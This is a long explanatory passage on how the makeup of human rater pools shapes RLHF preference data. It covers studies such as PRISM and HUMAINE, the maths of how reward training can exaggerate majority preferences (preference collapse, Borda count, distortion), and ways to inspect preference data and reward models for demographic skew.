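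Different groups brought up somewhat different topics. Women and non-binary people talked about gender and LGBTQ+ identity more than men did, and older people talked more about elections and travel. Black participants discussed climate change less than White participants did, and people in every region outside the United States asked about abortion less often than Americans did. Kirk and colleagues tested the links between traits and topics and found that 11% were significant at the 1% level, about eleven times as many as chance would produce. Still, most topics attracted a mixture of people. In 84% of the small clusters of similar prompts, the participants were at least as diverse as a random draw.

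The ranking of the models also varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, a small Llama model from Meta ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation is probably chance, since random samples of 100 participants barely separated the top ten models. Rankings also varied with the type of conversation. Zephyr did well on controversial subjects but not in conversations with no set subject, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

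Kirk and colleagues simulated panels choosing one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew panels from their American sample, took the model each panel rated highest, and checked how well it suited other people. Panels of ten often chose worse models than panels of 100. Panels of 100 White people chose models that suited the whole sample slightly better than those chosen by mixed panels, but suited non-White people less well. A developer who checked only average satisfaction would have missed the worse fit for non-White people.

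No panel could have pleased everyone, because even the most popular model among Americans came first only 45% of the time when a participant compared it with up to three others.

### Judging fairness and safety

Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, studied a more contentious kind of judgement. They showed 1,000 crowdworkers pairs of often offensive comments that differed only in the group they mentioned, such as one religion or another. For each of 20 pairs, workers said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other. They also guessed what the average American would say.

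The table compares groups' odds of answering that unequal treatment could be justified. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Groups compared | Own view | Guess about the average American |
|---|---|---|
| Men with women | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| White with non-White people | 0.94 | 0.91* |
| People aged 38 and over with younger people | 0.85* | 1.27* |
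| Independents with Democrats | 0.81* | 0.68* |
| Republicans with Democrats | 1.10 | 1.13* |
| High-school education with a bachelor's degree | 0.79* | 0.72* |
| No high-school education with a bachelor's degree | 0.56* | 0.46* |
| LGBTQ+ people with others | 0.94 | 1.25* |

These differences are modest. If 30% of graduates thought unequal treatment could be justified, a ratio of 0.79 would mean that about 25% of people with a high-school education agreed. The effects may be even smaller on ordinary material, because Lerner and colleagues chose pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed.

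The paper's summary lists race and LGBTQ+ identity among the traits that produced significant gaps, but the table shows significant gaps for these traits only in guesses about other people. (The discussion of age also reverses the direction of the figures.) Background affected those guesses more clearly than it affected people's own views. A company may therefore make its choice of raters matter more by telling them to set their tastes aside and judge as a typical user would.

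Lerner and colleagues then trained small models to predict each group's answers. A model trained on men's answers predicted women's answers with 62.7% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for a model trained on women's answers and 50% for chance. Models trained on different groups differed measurably in other tests, but they did not generally work best for the group they were trained on.

With only about ten ratings per pair, researchers can compare groups across many pairs but not on a single one. Several studies at Google used a better design, with dozens of ratings of each conversation. In these conversations, paid testers tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad reply, and raters then said whether its last reply was safe. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,340 of the conversations, each rated by 60 to 104 people in the United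 States or India.

In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this reply unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The majority verdict on it therefore depends on who the raters are. Homan and colleagues picked the example to illustrate disagreement, so it does not show how often verdicts change. Across all the conversations, race alone had no clear effect on safety ratings once the researchers held other traits constant.

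Combinations of traits mattered more. Homan and colleagues estimate that East Asian women were less than half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so. The second result may reflect country as much as ethnicity, because some raters lived in India. Age also had a strong effect, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. The text says older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, while a chart caption says "unsafe" ratings fell with age.

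Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, asked whether members of a group agree with one another more than they agree with outsiders. They divided agreement within the group by agreement with everyone else, so a result above 1 suggests a shared perspective. To test whether chance could explain the result, they shuffled the raters' demographic details many times and checked how often the shuffled groups looked as distinctive as the real ones.

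They applied this to 350 of those conversations, all rated by the same 104 Americans. Of the groups defined by a single trait, only Latino raters stood out, with a ratio of 1.14. White men had a ratio of 1.26, partly because they chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. But the pool included only nine White men, so two or three unusual raters could have changed the result.

The two studies seem to disagree about race because they measure different things. Members of a group can agree with each other unusually well without being stricter or more lenient on average. The two studies also share data, so they do not confirm each other independently.

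Data cleaning may hide some differences between raters. *DICES Dataset* (2023), the source of the 350 conversations, left out 19 raters because of doubts about quality. Homan and colleagues excluded 31 in all, after first flagging people who disagreed with others unusually often, gave the same answer repeatedly, or worked too fast or too slowly. They checked each person's answers by hand before removing anyone, but a sincere rater with rare views would still have been more likely to be flagged.

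Prabhakaran and colleagues also analysed a much larger pool of 4,309 people in 21 countries, who rated how offensive social media posts were. Here region mattered most clearly, with ratios of 1.36 for Sub-Saharan Africa and 1.31 for North America. Young adults also agreed with one another slightly more than with others.

### Differences between men and women

Men and women rated much alike in these studies, although most of the concern about Wikipedia is about gender. In the fairness study, the odds ratio was 1.01, where 1 would mean no difference. In the offensiveness study, the agreement ratios were 1.02 for women and 0.98 for men, neither distinguishable from chance. Homan and colleagues estimated an 89% probability of some difference between men's and women's safety ratings, but only a 38% probability of a large one.

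Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, also found little difference between groups on everyday dilemmas. They collected about 23,000 judgements from 550 people, mostly in the United States and England. In one scenario, someone has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Men and women each chose the more assertive option 49% of the time, and women chose the more empathetic option 41% of the time, compared with 43% for men. Choices were also similar across age groups and nationalities, although people under 35 chose the empathetic option somewhat more often (47%) than older people (41% or 42%).

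These averages cover hundreds of scenarios, so opposite differences could cancel out. If women were more willing than men to confront a gossiping colleague and less willing to confront a landlord, their overall rate of assertive choices could still match men's. With about ten raters per scenario, the researchers could not reliably compare men and women within a single scenario.

Some results suggest that gender matters in narrower ways. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the models chosen by panels of 100 American men suited the whole sample less well than the models chosen by mixed panels of the same size. That sample had only about 300 people, and the result may not hold for newer models. Gender also affected which subjects people raised. A mostly male project such as OpenAssistant, where volunteers wrote the prompts as well as judging the replies, may therefore have lost more because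 topics were missing than because men and women prefer different replies.

Most of these studies include too few non-binary people for a reliable comparison. Lerner and colleagues had 12 responses from non-binary people and left those responses out of the gender analysis. In the offensiveness study, the 41 people who gave another gender agreed with one another about twice as much as with everyone else, but this result needs to be checked in a larger sample.

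### HUMAINE and the effect of age

The largest study of this kind is HUMAINE, which Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They paid 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States to compare 28 models. Each participant chose a subject and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. Participants then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities, including task performance and communication style.

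The researchers recruited people in 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or politics within each country. They measured disagreement by how many places a model's rank in one group differed from its overall rank, ignoring direction. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups.

Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it fell to fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among older people in both countries, and first overall after the researchers weighted the results to match census data. Older people also called the overall contest a tie slightly more often, 12.5% of the time compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

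The study did not group participants by gender, so its finding that age mattered most means only that age mattered more than ethnicity and politics. All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants and so has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters. They have published the participants' judgements, so other researchers can check the analysis.

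The age difference may come from the subjects people chose to discuss rather than from their taste. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about programming, the two groups could rank models differently even if they had the same standards. Having everyone judge the same conversations would separate the two explanations, though the conversations would be less natural.

Chance also contributes to the shifts in rank. Each of the 22 groups made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so the average model appeared in only about 130 to 190 of them. A win rate based on 160 comparisons is typically off by about four percentage points. Petrova and colleagues' statistical model reduces this error by drawing on the whole dataset, but they do not report how far ranks would shift between groups formed at random. The same kind of error affects every trait, so it is a poor explanation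 for why age produced a shift about twice as large as ethnicity or politics did.

### What the 1% figure measures

In June 2026 the same team published a follow-up, Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, that seems to contradict this. It covers 51 models and 50,769 votes with a clear winner, and reports that demographics explain about 1% of how people judge. That figure is based on two measurements, but neither measures which model people prefer.

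To compare how participants made their judgements, the team checked whether their ratings of the four narrower qualities supported their overall choice. In about 42% of votes, nearly all the ratings favoured the chosen model. In 41%, some qualities favoured it and the rest were tied, and in 17%, at least one quality favoured the losing model. Demographic groups differed by only about one percentage point in how often their votes fit each pattern. The team also measured effort by how much people wrote in their optional comments, and demographic group predicted about 1% of the variation.

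Two groups could match on both measures and still prefer different models. Yet the report says that demographics "barely move what people prefer" and treats the 1% as a measure of how well they predict votes. The team's direct attempts to predict votes are better evidence for that claim. Using the content of the conversations, the team could predict the winner about 66% of the time, and adding information about the rater hardly helped. This suggests that background predicts one person's choice poorly, although the report gives no separate figure for demographics alone.

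Rankings also differed clearly between countries. DeepSeek's models and the largest Qwen model ranked three to four places higher in the United States than in the United Kingdom, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked higher in the United Kingdom by the same margin. Prolific attributes this to a slight leaning in each person's choices, which is enough to reorder nearly tied models when averaged over thousands of people.

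In an invented example, five models each compete against a large field of others, and half the voters are older. The two age groups agree about every model except D. Among older voters, D does two points better than its overall average, and among younger voters it does two points worse.

| Model | Win rate, everyone | Win rate, older voters | Win rate, younger voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51.0% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
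| B | 50.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| C | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| D | 49.5% | 51.5% | 47.5% |
| E | 49.0% | 49.0% | 49.0% |

Model D ranks fourth overall, first among older voters and last among younger ones. But knowing a voter's age helps very little in predicting whether D will win a particular vote. Guessing that D will win with older voters and lose with younger ones is right 52% of the time, compared with 50.5% for always guessing that D will lose. Age explains about 0.16% of the variation in D's results (0.02² divided by 0.25, the variance of a nearly even vote).

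Both of Prolific's findings can therefore be true. A shift of three places is weak evidence of how strongly two groups disagree, and the win rates would be more informative. Win rates also matter more for a reward model, which is trained on votes rather than leaderboard positions, although training can sometimes amplify a small imbalance in those votes.

### Ratings that are not preferences

Some of the disagreement between raters may come from individuals rating inconsistently, rather than from differences in background or taste. In the PRISM data, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100.

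Inconsistency makes group differences harder to find. If 30% of the ratings in each of two groups are coin flips, a real gap of 10 percentage points between them will look like a gap of 7. Recruiting a more balanced pool is unlikely to reduce the inconsistency. In a second dataset, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of it. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stress during the work could also shift ratings, but they have not yet tested this.

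Also in the second dataset, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed 18.6% of majority verdicts. The verdicts became stricter because those raters tended to give lower harm scores. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the results.

Another possible explanation is that someone who rates almost everything between 90 and 100 has less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the whole scale. A filter for consistency could therefore favour people with severe views, even if the views of the raters it removes are equally genuine. Asking people to rate the same prompts again a few weeks later, and comparing raters with similar average scores, would help to distinguish between the two explanations. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

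### Where background matters most

Raters can disagree widely for reasons unrelated to their backgrounds. Before their conversations, Kirk and colleagues' participants rated how important various qualities were in a language model. Nearly everyone wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. The importance of a model reflecting their own values averaged only 54, and the scores varied widely. People disagree far more about values than about accuracy, but if that disagreement didn't follow age or gender, a pool that matched the population on both could still miss one side.

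The evidence that groups rate differently is strongest for questions that involve a group's own history, as with the reply about lynching, or local ideas of what is offensive. Raters' politics and education also affected their judgements of fairness. On questions like these, leaving out the relevant group can change the result, and collecting more ratings from the same people will not correct it.

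Age changed the rankings in HUMAINE even though most conversations were ordinary requests for information. Older people called a tie on how well two models did the task 39% of the time, compared with 32% for younger people. All age groups declared ties on communication style at similar rates. Background may therefore affect how people judge competence as well as tone, particularly when two models are close.

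Where one answer is plainly wrong, a rater's expertise should matter more than their age or politics. A developer unsure whether its questions are of this kind could have its usual raters and a small balanced group rate the same few hundred answers, then rate some of them again later. If the two groups' ratings differ by more than individual raters' ratings change over time, and by more than the ratings of randomly formed groups differ, the makeup of the pool is affecting the data.

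## Working out how training turns a majority into a rule

When two groups of raters disagree, their disagreement normally reaches the reward model as a single pooled percentage. Further training can keep that percentage, soften it or push it close to 100%. Which of these happens depends largely on one setting and on how the language model behaved before that training.

### From pooled ratings to a score

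In the example of the user panicking about a presentation, let *x* be the brisk reply and *y* the sympathetic one. Suppose group A supplies 85% of the ratings and picks *x* 70% of the time, while group B supplies the other 15% and picks *x* 20% of the time. The 85% and 15% are shares of ratings, so B could be half the raters if its members rate much less than A's. The pooled rate for *x* is 0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 62.5%.

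Developers usually convert such rates into scores with the *Bradley-Terry formula*, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give as

P(*x* beats *y*) = e^*r*(*x*) / (e^*r*(*x*) + e^*r*(*y*)).

P is the probability that a rater picks *x* over *y*, *r*(*x*) and *r*(*y*) are the two scores, and e is about 2.718. P depends only on the gap between the scores, which equals the natural logarithm of the odds, here ln(0.625/0.375), or 0.51. A gap of zero would mean an even split, and a gap of 2 would mean that 88% of ratings favoured *x*.

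### How a weak penalty exaggerates the majority

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty on moving away from the starting model. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without a penalty the language model may end up giving one high-scoring answer every time. If training finds the best possible trade-off between high scores and a low penalty, then

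π(*x*)/π(*y*) = π₀(*x*)/π₀(*y*) × e^((*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*))/β).

Here π(*x*) is the probability that the trained model gives answer *x* to this prompt, π₀(*x*) is the same probability for the starting model, and β (beta) is the strength of the penalty. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by a factor that grows with the score gap and shrinks as the penalty gets stronger. Direct preference optimization has the same target odds.

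Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either reply. With β at 1, the odds become e^0.51, or 1.67 to 1, and the trained model gives the brisk reply 62.5% of the time, matching the ratings. With β at 0.1, the odds are e^5.1, or about 165 to 1, and it gives the brisk reply 99.4% of the time. The model is then far more one-sided than group A, which dominated its training but picked the brisk reply only 70% of the time.

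The table shows how much a balanced pool would help, first with the original group B and then with a group B that picks *x* 60% of the time.

| B picks *x* | Ratings from A and B | Pooled rate for *x* | Model gives *x*, β = 1 | Model gives *x*, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85% and 15% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 50% and 50% | 45% | 45% | 12% |
| 60% | 85% and 15% | 68.5% | 68.5% | 99.96% |
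| 60% | 50% and 50% | 65% | 65% | 99.8% |

Balancing the pool almost reverses the model's behaviour in the first case but changes almost nothing in the second, because there both groups lean the same way. A skewed pool matters most where it changes which reply the majority of ratings favours. With the original group B, that happens when A supplies 60% of the ratings. At β = 0.1, increasing A's share from 55% to 65% raises the brisk reply from 27% to 73% of answers, while increasing it from 85% to 95% adds only half a percentage point. A developer with limited money for recruiting would therefore do best to look for questions on which the pool is nearly evenly split and its groups disagree.

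Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this effect *preference collapse*. With no penalty, the best-scoring model gives the majority's answer every time, even if raters split 51% to 49%. They also show that β = 1 reproduces the raters' split only if the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, which is rare. When they drew two answers to the same prompt from small open models, one was usually overwhelmingly more likely than the other. This may be because an answer's probability is the product of its word probabilities, so any particular long answer is far less likely than a short one.

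Uneven starting odds can also work against the majority. If the starting model favoured the sympathetic reply by 1,000 to 1, training on the 85/15 pool at β = 0.1 would raise the probability of the brisk reply to only about 14%. Someone who saw the finished model might conclude that its raters preferred sympathy, when most of their ratings favoured the brisk reply.

Developers sometimes want training to exaggerate a majority. If *x* gave the right dose of a medicine and *y* the wrong one, turning 62.5% into 99.4% would be an improvement. Rafailov and colleagues similarly argue that a model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but should not repeat it in half its answers. This argument does not apply to matters of taste. Members of group B would choose the sympathetic reply four times out of five, but the model would almost never give it to them.

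### Why training behaves like a Borda count

Most prompts have more than two possible answers, and the pooled rates between them may not fit on a single scale. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied this case in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects ratings but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They proved that the scores learned in standard training rank answers in the same order as the *Borda count*, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of beating another answer picked at random.

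Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that fitting the Bradley-Terry formula gives the highest scores to the answers with the highest average win rates. Fitting adjusts each answer's score until its predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted average.

Suppose a share *p* of raters ranks three answers *x*, *y*, *z* from best to worst, and everyone else ranks them *y*, *z*, *x*.

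1. Answer *x* beats each of the others with probability *p*, so its Borda count is *p*.
2. Answer *y* beats *x* with probability 1 − *p* and always beats *z*, so its count is the average of 1 − *p* and 1, or 1 − *p*/2.
3. Answer *x* therefore comes first only if *p* is greater than 1 − *p*/2, which means greater than two-thirds.

If 60% of raters put *x* first, *x* scores 0.6 and loses to *y*, which scores 0.7. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an equivalent example in which three people out of five like blue best, but red wins by seven points to six. Suppose 60% of a product's users put *x* first but 70% of its raters do. Then *x* wins, although *y* would have won with a representative pool of raters. With three or more answers, skew can therefore change the result even when most people in both groups put the same answer first, so a developer can't rely on checking whether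 more than half the raters favour an answer.

The two-thirds threshold assumes that raters see all three answers equally often. If *z* makes up only a tenth of the answers drawn for comparison, *x* needs 55% of raters, and if *z* makes up half, *x* needs 75%. Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the threshold could rise just because the model produced many versions of *z*. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, though someone still has to decide which answers count as similar.

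*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that direct preference optimization follows the Borda count too, and that its result still depends on which answers were compared, even with more data. The paper illustrates this with a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. A Borda count ranked first an option that was only the second or third choice of Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. A modest change in how often each option appeared as the alternative changed the winner.

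A Borda count has some appeal for settling disagreements because it favours answers that few people object to. Critics say this rewards blandness. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of users love long summaries, a third love short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Standard training ranks medium summaries first, although either long or short ones would satisfy users more on average.

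Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also gives raters a reason to lie. In the example with 60% for *x*, *x*'s supporters could pretend to prefer *z* to *y*. That would cut *y*'s count from 0.7 to 0.4, and *x* would win. A few determined volunteers who supply much of the data would be in a good position to try this.

### How much satisfaction training can lose

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from well-off families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This benefits the majority slightly, but poorer students may never find out how they could afford college.

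Even a representative pool might not prevent this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, consider a population in which 70% of people slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. In their model, the first group picks its favourite about 73% of the time. Even if the second group picks its own favourite almost every time, the population as a whole still picks the first option about 51% of the time, so that option gets the higher score. If the 30% cared ten times as much, the data would hardly change, because they already choose the same way nearly every time.

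Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to strong feelings risks catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences. They also show that standard training does rank answers by average satisfaction if differences between raters act like random noise of the same kind for every answer. That condition is more plausible for small differences in attention or mood than for a disagreement between rich and poor students.

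Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the loss can get. Their measure, *distortion*, is the highest average satisfaction a model could have given its users divided by what the trained model gives them. A distortion of 2 means that users get half of what was possible. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and a number *k* describes how decisive raters are. At *k* = 1, someone who finds one answer perfect and the other worthless picks the perfect one 73% of the time, and at *k* = 5 they do so 99.3% of the time. (Gölz and colleagues write *k* as β, but it has nothing to do with the penalty.)

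If each person judges only one pair, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(*k*/2) × (1 + e^−*k*)/(1 − e^−*k*),

no matter how many people take part. This comes to 1.08 at *k* = 1 and 2.53 at *k* = 5. To prove it, Gölz and colleagues imagine a small minority who love one answer and a majority who slightly prefer all the others. They choose the group sizes so that every comparison splits evenly. The data then look the same whichever answer the minority loves, so no method can find it. More decisive raters make the problem worse because they choose the same way whether they care a little or a lot.

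Standard RLHF has a worse limit. Without a penalty, its distortion can reach about *k* when *k* is large, and can never exceed the square of the formula above, which is 6.4 at *k* = 5. With a penalty, the worst case grows exponentially with *k*. In the example behind this result, raters nearly always compare answers *a* and *b* with a popular third answer, *c*, and rarely with each other. Most people slightly prefer *a* to *b*, but a tiny minority loves *b*, so *b* beats *c* slightly more often than *a* does. If the starting model hardly ever writes *c* and the penalty keeps it that way, training makes the model write *b* almost every time. A minority can therefore also win by accident, depending on which answers people compared.

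These are worst cases, and there is less evidence about typical losses. Aouad and colleagues simulated raters with language-model personas based on real people. Standard training produced preferences that differed from the population's average on 12% of comparisons, and their method reduced this to 8%. If real raters behave similarly, most of the model's preferences would match the average, but the errors could still mainly affect one group.

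An alternative called *Nash learning* doesn't use scores. It looks for a model whose answers would not lose on average to any other model's in head-to-head votes, and Gölz and colleagues proved that its worst case equals the unavoidable minimum. But it would not help group B, because with only two answers and no penalty, Nash learning always gives the majority's choice. The 85/15 pool would therefore produce the brisk reply every time.

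The guarantee also assumes that raters are a random sample of users, and it covers only the average user. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) measured distortion for separate groups, using people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person. Under Nash learning, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning it got about 78% of the satisfaction that the best single policy for that group could have given it. A method that used group membership reduced the distortion to 1.08.

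### Where real training departs from the theory

The Borda result assumes that the reward model gives each answer a single score for everybody, has no information about the rater, and can set each score to whatever value fits best. For the trained model to give only the top-ranked answer, the developer must also optimise hard, with little or no penalty. Real training meets these conditions only partly. Developers may stop early, for example, which leaves the model closer to its starting point and less one-sided than the formula predicts.

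Other choices exaggerate a majority before the penalty has any effect. One is keeping only the majority's choice when several people have rated the same pair. If five raters drawn at random from the 85/15 pool judge each pair, the brisk reply wins 72.5% of these votes, up from 62.5% of individual ratings. Halpern and colleagues note that the practice also replaces the Borda count with a rule that ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the three-answer example, *x* would then need only half the raters instead of two-thirds.

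More commonly, only one person judges each pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that standard training does follow head-to-head majorities in that case. This offers limited reassurance, because the "majority" on each pair is then whoever happened to judge it.

With one rating per pair, a reward model can only learn how divided people are by generalising from similar prompts. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works for a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. For 150 pairs of answers, three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 where the prompt had a single correct answer, but only 0.57 where it had several. The estimates are guesses, but the results suggest that converting a 62.5% pooled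 rate into a 0.51 score gap is least reliable on matters of taste.

Reward models can also make errors because they have to generalise. Voters in an election consider a fixed list of candidates, but *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out that a reward model must also score answers nobody has rated. The model uses the same internal settings to score every answer, so improving the fit on one comparison can worsen it on another. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that some simple reward models can rank two answers the wrong way round even when every rater agrees about them, though the proof does not show that this is common.

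Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on real data, using Anthropic's comparisons from 2022. Some raters had judged which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful, but the reward model was trained without that information. The researchers then tested reward models on pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful reply higher 52.4% of the time, and one trained only on the harmlessness ratings did so 3.7% of the time. A model trained on both did so 25.1% of the time, a compromise that neither group of raters had been instructed to make.

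However, when raters write their own prompts, as in arenas, a prompt's language or subject can hint at who the rater is. If group B mostly wrote in Spanish, a reward model could learn to favour sympathetic answers in Spanish and brisk ones in English, preserving B's preferences even though A dominated the pool. Members of B who wrote in English would still get the answer A preferred.

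## Checking what the trained model has learned

A skewed pool of raters may not produce a skewed model, and a model's skew can come from other sources. To find out whether a model is skewed and why, researchers have to examine the preference data, then the reward model, then the finished language model. Each stage adds possible causes, so a pattern is easiest to trace to the raters if it already appears in the preference data. The best evidence comes from comparing copies of the same model trained on different groups' ratings.

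### Inspecting the preference data

If a dataset is public, anyone can look at which answers its raters chose. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, describe a way to do this without deciding in advance what to look for:

1. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's numbers from the other's.
2. Train a small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe each difference using about four out of 32 possible features.
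3. Have a language model read pairs in which a feature is strong and describe it in words, such as "uses emojis". Test the description on 300 other pairs.
4. Estimate how much each feature helps an answer to win, using

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b* × feature + *c* × difference in length.

*P* is the probability that the first answer wins, and *b* measures the effect of the feature among answers of similar length. The researchers applied the method to seven English-language datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows some of the results.

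| Raters | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit users | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| PRISM participants | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena voters | Refuses a request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena voters | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |

Users on Reddit and in the arena were also more likely to prefer an answer if it contained flippant jokes, but Anthropic's crowdworkers were less likely to. A developer that mixes these datasets therefore trains on contradictory preferences.

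The differences in the table may reflect the tasks as well as the populations. Anthropic asked some of its crowdworkers to pick out the more harmful reply, and recorded the other one as preferred. Arena voters had no such instruction and were judging answers to their own requests. Someone who has just asked a chatbot for something it ought to refuse will probably vote for the answer that complies. Even if an arena's voters matched the population, their votes could show the same dislike of refusals if they used it in the same way.

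Raters can also only choose between the answers they see. In the PRISM project and a later dataset, Community Alignment, people were asked to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model, prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and differed more in content. In that dataset, emphasising environmental sustainability cut an answer's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read some of the examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model might still learn to give lower scores to answers that emphasise sustainability when it is relevant.

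Arena voters' dislike of refusals had a large effect on training. A small reward model trained on their votes picked the safe answer 8.9% of the time on a standard safety test, where guessing would have scored 25%. When the researchers reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where this dislike was strongest, the score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss of other abilities. This traces the unsafe behaviour to particular votes, but it does not show how a different group of people would have voted, because the researchers substituted their own judgement.

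Very different groups of raters share some preferences. French voters on compar:IA also favour formatting, according to *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which analysed about 137,000 votes with a clear winner. The analysis controlled for which model wrote each answer and for the answer's length, formatting and language. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into 52.6% to 47.4%. The same increase in variety of vocabulary was associated with 16.8% higher odds. Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

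Voters may be swayed by presentation, or better answers may be better organised. The adjusted rankings were no closer to independent tests of ability than the raw ones, so Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both. Showing people the same text with and without bold would help separate the two explanations.

Community Alignment's raters also preferred lists to paragraphs on average, so a more representative pool would probably still reward formatting. But its records identify individual raters, and an estimated 18% of them preferred paragraphs. The strength of the preference for lists varied with age, education and gender. Following the majority's taste can therefore give a sizeable minority answers they like less, and that minority may be larger in some groups than in others.

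### Probing the reward model

A reward model will score any text, so researchers can ask it about subjects its raters never saw. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models 493 questions from Pew surveys of Americans, scored every available answer, and converted the scores into percentages. Elle then compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups, using

alignment = average of 1 − *D*/(*N* − 1).

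*N* is the number of answer options for a question, arranged in order, and *D* is how many places the model's answers would have to move, on average, to match the group's. Suppose a question has four options, and a group splits evenly between the first two while the model always chooses the first. Half the model's answers would have to move one place, so *D* is 0.5 and alignment is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83.

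The seven models ranked the groups in a fairly similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67. They came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. Early surveys of paid raters found that most had degrees, so this result is unexpected. When reward models from several developers favour the same groups, the cause may be something they share, such as similar pretraining text, rather than one company's choice of raters.

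A reward model's resemblance to a particular group could also be a side effect of the measure. A reward model whose scores are all close together produces nearly equal percentages for every answer, so it will look most like whichever group is most divided. Doubling all its scores would leave its ranking of the answers unchanged but could bring it closer to a different group.

Comparing a reward model's scores with real people's ratings avoids this problem. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine reward models on pairs of answers that PRISM participants had rated, and counted how often the model and the participant scored the same answer higher. The table shows the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

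| Trait | Smallest gap among the nine models (points) | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |

The gap between the highest and lowest groups tends to be larger when a trait has many small groups, as religion does, so the religion figures may be less alarming than they look. For one model, a religion gap of 10.1 points was not statistically significant. A group would also agree less with any model if it rated less consistently or asked harder questions, since participants rated answers to their own questions.

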